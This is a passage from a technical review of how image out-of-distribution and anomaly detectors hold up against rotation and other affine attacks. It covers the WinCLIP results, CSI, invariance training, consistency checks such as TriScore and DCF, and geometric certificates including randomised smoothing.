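*Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (Stangl, Arvinte and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest later experiment, an attack on WinCLIP. WinCLIP finds scratches and cracks in photographs of manufactured objects without training on those objects. It uses CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. WinCLIP gives every pixel a score, and its pixel-level AUROC is the probability that a random defective pixel scores higher than a random defect-free one.

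For each photograph, the attack optimized a rotation of up to 90 degrees either way, a hue shift and a saturation change, using at most 200 gradient steps and five starting points. On MVTec, a standard set of such photographs, the pixel-level AUROC fell from 0.801 to 0.598. On VisA, a harder set, it fell from 0.764 to 0.403. A larger version of CLIP started lower and fell from 0.591 to 0.264 on MVTec and from 0.593 to 0.199 on VisA.

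Stangl and colleagues handled image borders more carefully. They filled empty corners by copying the nearest pixel of the photograph and used only objects that rotation would not cut off, mostly on plain backgrounds. They left out leather and wood because their texture fills the frame, and a badly filled corner could look like a defect.

Another experiment varied the angle without an attacker, applying the same rotation to every photograph of an object. The AUROC differed between the best and worst angles by up to 0.10 for capsules in MVTec and by up to 0.4 for one kind of circuit board in VisA. Since the experiment controlled for the borders, these differences are good evidence that rotation on its own can impair a detector built on CLIP.

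Attacks that changed only colour did more damage than attacks that also included rotation. An attacker who can rotate the picture can also leave it unrotated, so the true worst case for the combined attack must be worse than the figures Stangl and colleagues report. They blame the search's failure to find it on the uneven loss surface for the angle, which also made gradient search fail on classifiers.

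A third version of CLIP, adversarially trained against pixel changes, lost less in the attack, but its AUROC had little room to fall. It dropped from 0.377 on unaltered MVTec photographs to 0.242.

The task differs from usual OOD detection because WinCLIP detects small defects in familiar objects, and the attack altered photographs of both undamaged and damaged ones. The results make it plausible that CLIP-based OOD detectors are also sensitive to rotation, but the numbers are not reliable estimates for those detectors.

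### Detectors in current use

Many detectors now in use are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from an already trained classifier. There seems to be no published worst-case affine test of them, and no published replication of the 2022 experiment. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors against pixel attacks that targeted the classifier's label rather than the detector's score. They describe the Mahalanobis detector as partially robust, but in the 2022 experiment a pixel attack on the score itself reduced that detector's AUROC on faces to 0.035.

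The large study by Krumpl and colleagues uses eight outlier sets, from close relatives of the inlier classes to handwritten digits, and scores each image without transforming it. Its networks would suit an affine test because they share one design and differ only in training. Many were trained on heavily altered photographs, so a tester could find out which training alterations make a detector more robust to rotation and which make it less robust.

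The field's definition of robustness may partly explain the gap. The survey by Karunanayake and colleagues defines robust OOD detection as giving the right answer for every change within a norm ball, so a tester who follows this definition would not search over rotations.

Vision transformers, a newer network design, are also untested in this way. Yoon and colleagues wanted to include one but did not, because its code used a different library. They suspected it would be vulnerable, since such detectors do well on ordinary outliers but fail under small pixel changes. Their own results give reason for caution about that guess, because robustness to pixel changes was a poor predictor of robustness to affine changes. On house numbers, for example, CSI lost more than a third of its AUROC under the pixel attack but only 6% under the affine attack.

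## Defences: training, consistency checks and certificates

Most defences that might protect a detector from affine attacks come from research on classifiers. Some train the network on transformed images, others compare its outputs on several transformed copies of an input, and a few prove a bound on its output over a range of transformations. CSI, the detector that best withstood the affine search, trains on rotated images and averages its score over transformed copies of each input.

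### How CSI works

CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances", dates from 2020 and needs no class labels. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two versions of one image and different features to different images. CSI also counts a rotated inlier as a different image. Each training step works like this:

1. CSI takes a batch of inliers and makes two versions of each by random cropping and resizing, mirroring and changes of colour.
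2. It rotates every version by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
3. It adjusts the network so that two versions of the same image at the same rotation get similar features and all other pairs get different ones. An image and its own rotated copy count as one of these other pairs.
4. It also trains the network to recognise which of the four rotations it is seeing.

For a version a whose partner is b, the loss in step 3 is

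−log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σ_c exp(s(a, c)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of the features, τ is a constant, and c runs over every other version in the batch, including b. Suppose τ is 0.5, and a has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner, 0.1 with an unrelated image and 0.5 with its own rotated copy. The loss is then 0.50. If training lowers the similarity with the rotated copy to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.23.

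To score a new input, CSI finds the most similar training image and multiplies that similarity by the length of the input's feature vector, which tends to be longer for inliers. It adds a term for how clearly the network recognises the rotation. It repeats this for all four rotations of the input, usually with several random crops as well, and combines the results. A high total indicates an inlier, so the detector score f is the negative of this total.

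### Why CSI might resist affine attacks

Yoon and colleagues suggest that CSI does well because its training uses similar transformations, but they did not test versions of CSI with parts removed. At least three parts could explain the result: contrastive learning on random crops, the use of rotated inliers as outliers, and the averaging.

Contrastive learning on crops teaches a network to ignore enlargement and shifts, because a resized random crop is an enlarged and shifted copy of the image. This training cannot be enough by itself, since SSD learns in much the same way as CSI and did far worse under affine attack. Unlike CSI, SSD does not treat rotated inliers as outliers, and it scores a single view of the input by its Mahalanobis distance. The two detectors also use different networks, so the comparison does not show which difference matters.

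If CSI has learned to treat tilt as a sign of an outlier, rotating an outlier makes it easier to detect, and the attacker does best to leave it upright. This would explain why the affine search gained nothing on faces. It also fits the high outlier scores that CSI gave to rotated airplanes. But CSI trained on quarter turns of inliers, while the attack tilted outliers by at most 45 degrees, so what CSI learned would have to generalize to smaller angles and unfamiliar objects.

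Averaging the scores of several copies of a picture makes it harder for an attacker to exploit an angle that scores low by chance. In the earlier example of noisy scores, an attacker who kept the lowest of 2,000 draws reduced the AUROC to 0.82. If the detector averages four copies with independent noise, the standard deviation of the noise halves and the AUROC falls only to about 0.93. Copies of one picture probably share many of their errors, so the real benefit should be smaller.

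A clear test would be to train CSI with and without rotated outliers, score each version with and without averaging, and run the affine search on all four combinations. Until someone runs it, Yoon and colleagues' explanation is plausible but unproven. Treating rotated inliers as outliers is also a drawback wherever the detector should accept a tilted stop sign, though researchers dispute this point.

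### Training classifiers on transformed images

Random augmentation applies a randomly chosen transformation to each training image. Worst-of-k training instead draws k transformations, finds the one with the highest loss, and trains on that. Invariance regularisation adds a penalty whenever the network's output changes under a transformation:

loss(T_u(x), y) + λ · KL(p(T_u(x)) ‖ p(x))

The first term is the usual classification loss on the transformed image, whose correct label is y. The second compares the class probabilities p before and after the transformation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k/q_k) is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If a rotation changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the predicted label stays the same but the penalty is 0.31. The method is therefore relevant to detectors, which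 depend on confidence as well as the label.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, and attacked the networks with the 775-point grid described earlier. The table gives the percentage of images each network labelled correctly.

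| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, worst case found | SVHN, unchanged | SVHN, worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Random augmentation | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Random augmentation with penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| Worst of 10 | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Worst of 10 with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |

Random augmentation provides most of the gain, and the penalty adds more with little extra computation. With the penalty, random augmentation does slightly better than worst-of-10 training without it. Raising k from 10 to 20 helped little and roughly tripled the training time. Yang and colleagues chose λ by its worst-case accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the penalised networks' results, but they report gains over a wide range of λ. A grid about ten times finer lowered accuracy only slightly.

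They also prove that, with unlimited data, robustness to transformations need not reduce ordinary accuracy as long as the transformations never change the correct label. In practice, worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised ordinary accuracy on SVHN and lowered it on CIFAR-10. SVHN's house numbers already appear at various angles, so robustness to rotation also helps on its ordinary test images.

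Designing the network around symmetries was less effective. One architecture handles quarter turns, mirroring and shifts consistently by construction, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the grid attack was only 16.9%, compared with 71.6% after training with random rotations. A network's handling of quarter turns may therefore be a poor predictor of its behaviour at 20 degrees, which is a reason to doubt that CSI's quarter turns alone explain its resistance.

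These defences get weaker as the attacker gains parameters. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, a digit classifier with worst-of-10 training kept 87.2% accuracy under a grid of rotations and shifts. When the attacker could use all six affine parameters, a network trained the same way kept 75.9% accuracy against 10 random transformations and 39.6% against 100. Ten draws sample a six-dimensional range sparsely in training and in testing, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably lower still.

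The same study tried to make the training search more efficient by storing the worst transformation found for each image and starting from it in the next pass through the data. With three parameters and 50 evaluations per training step, this raised accuracy under the grid to 90.1%. With six parameters and ten evaluations, one of the three training runs went badly wrong.

### Invariance does not make a network unsure

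All of these methods train on inliers. They teach a network to give a tilted truck the same label as an upright one, but they don't teach it to assign low confidence to an outlier such as a cat, whether or not the image is tilted.

Invariance to affine transformations can at best preserve a detector's ordinary performance. Suppose a traffic sign classifier gives an upright cat photo a confidence of 0.97. If the classifier is perfectly invariant, its confidence is 0.97 at every angle. The worst-case AUROC under an affine attack then equals the ordinary AUROC, but the detector misses this cat even without an attack.

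Even that benefit depends on the invariance extending to outliers. The penalty acts only on training images, so nothing in training limits how much the output changes when an unfamiliar object is rotated. Augmentation could also do harm, because it makes the network confident on a wider range of images. For example, a detector for the digit 6 that has learned to accept 6s at every angle will also accept some 9s.

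The connection is more direct for inlier attacks. If the detector should accept a tilted stop sign, training the network to stay confident on tilted signs is the right defence.

For outlier attacks, the natural remedy is to transform training outliers as well. ACET lowers the highest confidence that it finds in a norm ball around each outlier. An affine version would replace the ball with k random transformations:

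(average classification loss on inliers) + λ · (average over outliers z of the largest log Conf(T_u(z)) among k draws of u)

This proposal combines two existing methods, and the results above do not include a test of it. The invariance penalty would be even easier to extend because it needs no label, so it can be applied to outliers unchanged. It would still need a second term to lower the network's confidence on them.

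One result suggests that randomly transforming outliers during training is not enough. The certified detector GOOD was trained on outliers that AutoAugment had randomly rotated, shifted and sheared, among other changes. Under affine attack, it still had the lowest AUROC of the strong detectors on house numbers and a middling one on faces. This does not rule out worst-of-k training on outliers, because AutoAugment does not search for the worst transformation and GOOD is a shallow network with an unusual training objective.

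### Comparing predictions across copies

A detector can also transform the input itself and check whether the prediction changes. TriScore, introduced earlier as a combination of three scores, includes such a check. Gursoy and Mansard compare the class probabilities for the original image with those for a mirror image and for the central 90% of the picture, enlarged to full size. They measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

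JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

TriScore standardises the three scores on inliers and gives more weight to any score that is unusually high for the current input. For example, if the consistency score exceeds its typical upper range by 1.2 standard deviations while the other two stay within theirs, it gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others get about 0.11 each.

The main test counts attacked ImageNet photographs as outliers. On four networks, TriScore's average AUROC over ten attacks was between 0.621 and 0.720, 0.005 to 0.017 above the best of 15 other detectors. On ordinary outliers, its mean AUROC was 0.827, and seven of the other detectors did better, up to 0.871. The consistency check is most useful when an attack has corrupted the classifier's confidence. On one network, it separated attacked from clean photographs with an AUROC of about 0.70, while the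 energy score did no better than chance.

The Decision Consistency Framework (DCF) makes a similar comparison with six mild changes: a rotation of 2 degrees, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, define its score as

C = ½ S + ½ (1 − D)

where S is the share of the six changes that leave the predicted label alone and D is the average change in confidence. If the label survives five of the six and confidence moves by 0.06 on average, C is 0.89. A low value marks an outlier.

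On 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the DCF did worse than plain confidence at detecting outliers. Its AUROC was 0.841 on house numbers, compared with 0.890 for confidence, and 0.844 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.853. It also needs seven passes through the network instead of one. A version that used only the noise change did slightly better than confidence on house numbers, at 0.910, but not on CIFAR-100.

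Kalita and Singh offer a good explanation for why consistency adds so little. Let the margin be the gap between the two largest logits, and let Δ be the change in the logits when the image changes. They prove that the label can flip only if

margin ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

Images with small margins therefore flip most easily, and plain confidence already identifies them. Consistency adds information only if the logits of wrongly labelled images also move further than those of correctly labelled images with the same margin. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. The experiment concerned mislabelled inliers, but by the same reasoning, a consistency check helps detect outliers only if their logits are less stable than their margins suggest.

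The rotation in the DCF is also too small to be much of a geometric test. The framework takes the nearest pixel instead of interpolating. On medical images 28 pixels wide, a 2-degree rotation moves every position by less than half a pixel along each axis, so the image doesn't change. On 32-pixel images, it changes only the outermost two rows and columns on each side.

### Attackers who know about the check

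An attacker who knows about a consistency check can search for an image that passes it. Gursoy and Mansard ran such an attack on TriScore, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent at an l-infinity radius of 4/255. They sought changes to each photograph that would both change the classifier's label and lower the TriScore. TriScore's threshold flagged 5% of clean photographs. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the classifier mislabelled and TriScore accepted.

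| Network | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 86.5 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 99.3 |

The attack evaded detection for 85% to 99% of the photographs that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. Swin-T looked by far the safest network when the attacker ignored TriScore, but it was the least safe when the attacker targeted TriScore. Gursoy and Mansard therefore do not claim robustness against attackers who know about the detector.

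The DCF seems at first to hold up better. When the attacker heavily weighted keeping predictions stable, the DCF's AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones fell to 0.09 at a radius of 4/255 and 0.05 at 8/255. But only 6% and 9% of those attacks changed the label, compared with 98% and 100% for an attack that ignored the DCF. Under this one attack objective, an image usually could not both fool the classifier and keep its predictions stable.

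That protection would probably disappear for an outlier attack. An attacker who submits an image of a cat to a traffic sign classifier does not need to change the label, because any label is wrong. The image only has to look stable, and the experiment shows that an attacker can make images look more stable than clean ones.

Both tests limit the attacker to small pixel changes, so neither measures the threat from affine transformations. Consistency checks may do better against affine attacks. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a classifier come in scattered groups, so a small extra rotation may often expose an image that fools it at one angle. But an attacker who can query the whole detector would look for a wider range of deceptive angles, so a fair test would include the consistency check in the score that the affine search minimises.

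### Certificates for geometric transformations

A geometric certificate proves that the network's output stays within stated limits for every transformation in a range, including angles that no search has tried. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) build such a certificate by splitting the range of parameters into small cells, computing the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within a cell, and carrying these bounds through the network by interval bound propagation. If the resulting bounds show that the correct label scores highest in every cell, the certificate covers the whole range.

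The cells must be small because interval arithmetic overestimates the range of pixel values when a cell covers a wide range of shifts. Suppose a pixel lies between neighbours with values 0.2 and 0.8, and the attacker may shift the image by t pixels, with t between 0 and 1. The new value is (1 − t) × 0.2 + t × 0.8, which is always between 0.2 and 0.8. Interval arithmetic treats the two weights as independent, so it gives a range of 0 to 1. If the cell covers only shifts from 0.5 to 0.6, the true range is 0.50 to 0.56 and the calculated range is 0.48 to 0.58.

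The interpolation weights depend on the transformation and the image size but not on the pixel values, so the verifier computes them once and reuses them for thousands of images. This makes the verifier fast enough to use during training, where each step picks a random cell and penalises the network for the worst output that the pixel ranges allow.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way labels 80.5% of unaltered images correctly and has a certificate for 63.2% of images against all rotations of up to 10 degrees. Another network has certificates for 51.0% of images against 2-degree rotations combined with a 2% shear, and a third has them for 42.3% against 1-degree rotations combined with 1% changes of scale and contrast and a tiny change of brightness. These ranges are far narrower than those in the affine attack on detectors, partly because the number of cells grows exponentially with the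 number of parameters. At 100 cells per parameter, five parameters need 10 billion cells.

The method can also bound a numerical output instead of a label. For a network that steers a car from a camera image, the method bounds the steering angle over all camera rotations of up to 2 degrees. The certified range was 180 degrees wide with ordinary training, which is useless, and 5.4 degrees wide on average with certified training.

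### What a certificate for a detector would need

A certificate for an outlier has to show that confidence stays low under every allowed transformation. A classifier's certificate shows only that the same label scores highest under all of them, and confidence in that label can still be very high. The following construction, which is not a published certificate, combines the pixel ranges above with the confidence bound from GOOD.

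1. Split the allowed transformations into cells.
2. For each cell, compute the range of every pixel of the transformed outlier and carry the ranges through the network.
3. From the largest possible difference between each pair of logits, compute an upper bound on confidence, as GOOD does for a norm ball.
4. Take the highest of these bounds over all cells.

Let B be the largest upper bound on confidence across all the cells. The detector score 1 − Conf is then at least 1 − B for every version of the outlier. Suppose a detector flags anything with a confidence below 0.5, and the bounds for three cells are 0.22, 0.31 and 0.64. The certificate fails because the last bound is above 0.5. If splitting that cell gives bounds of 0.41 and 0.45, the certificate succeeds with B = 0.45. Comparing each outlier's B with the confidence of unaltered inliers would give a guaranteed minimum AUROC under affine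 attack.

The obstacle is that the cells must be very small. In the one-dimensional example, a cell 0.1 pixels wide gives a range of pixel values 0.1 wide. GOOD's norm ball on CIFAR-10 allows a range of only 0.02, and even its strictest guarantees on that dataset were barely better than chance. Matching that range would take cells 0.02 pixels wide, or 1,000 cells to cover shifts of up to 10 pixels either way. Covering shifts along both axes would take a million cells per image, before accounting for rotation.

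Training on geometric cells around outliers should tighten the bounds, as it did for steering. The designer could also follow ProoD and certify only a small inlier-detecting network in every cell, which would limit the final confidence regardless of the main classifier's size. Narrow ranges, such as rotations of a few degrees, seem a realistic starting point.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids cells by replacing the network with an average over random changes to the input. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to geometric transformations by adding Gaussian noise to the parameters, such as the angle. The smoothed classifier gives the label that wins most often. If that label wins with probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed label cannot change for any rotation smaller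 than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 15 degrees and p = 0.95, the certified range is 24.7 degrees.

This argument assumes that two successive rotations are the same as one rotation by the total angle. Interpolation breaks the assumption, because turning a photograph by 10 degrees and back leaves it slightly blurred. Fischer and colleagues therefore bound the interpolation error and add a second round of smoothing, with pixel noise, to account for it. They certify rotations of up to 30 degrees for half of the inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. These guarantees hold only with high probability, and smoothing may need up to 10,000 passes through the network per image.

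Testers and operators need different certificates. A tester has the original photo and can certify all its rotations. An operator receives a photo that someone may already have rotated, so the certificate has to cover every original it could have come from. Guaranteeing an AUROC requires only the tester's kind of certificate.

The same mathematics could bound a detector's confidence. Let p now be the average confidence over random rotations of an outlier. Apart from interpolation error, the average at any angle within r degrees is at most

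Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

If p is 0.2 and σ is 15 degrees, the average confidence cannot exceed 0.43 for any rotation of up to 10 degrees. Applying this bound to affine attacks on detectors is again a construction. The detector would have to use the average confidence as its score.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses smoothing to certify OOD detection, but against pixel changes measured in the l2 norm. Its system, DISTRO, adds noise to the input, removes it with one step of a diffusion model, and classifies the result. It also uses ProoD's certified network. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, DISTRO had an average AUROC of 0.987 without an attack. Under an l-infinity attack with a radius of 0.01, its average was 0.832, compared with 0.642 for ProoD.

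DISTRO's guaranteed l2 AUROC of 0.890 is harder to interpret, because it is not a guarantee against an attacker with a stated budget. If the top class has an average probability p above 0.5, the certificate limits confidence to p + 0.80 × Φ⁻¹(p) within a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.6 the limit is 0.80, but for p above about 0.66 the limit exceeds 1 and so has no effect. When p is 0.5 or less, there is no certificate, and Franco and colleagues assign a confidence of 0, the best possible value for an outlier. The slope limit in their proof holds for every image, so a fixed radius would have given a bound for these images too, although they say none is available.

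The l2 certificate also covers only very small geometric changes. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.12, so an image with p = 0.9 has a certified radius of 0.15. The one-pixel shift of a sharp edge described earlier changes the image by an l2 distance of 9.8, about 64 times that radius. The denoiser offers no obvious help either, because it removes fine noise, which a cleanly rotated photograph doesn't have.
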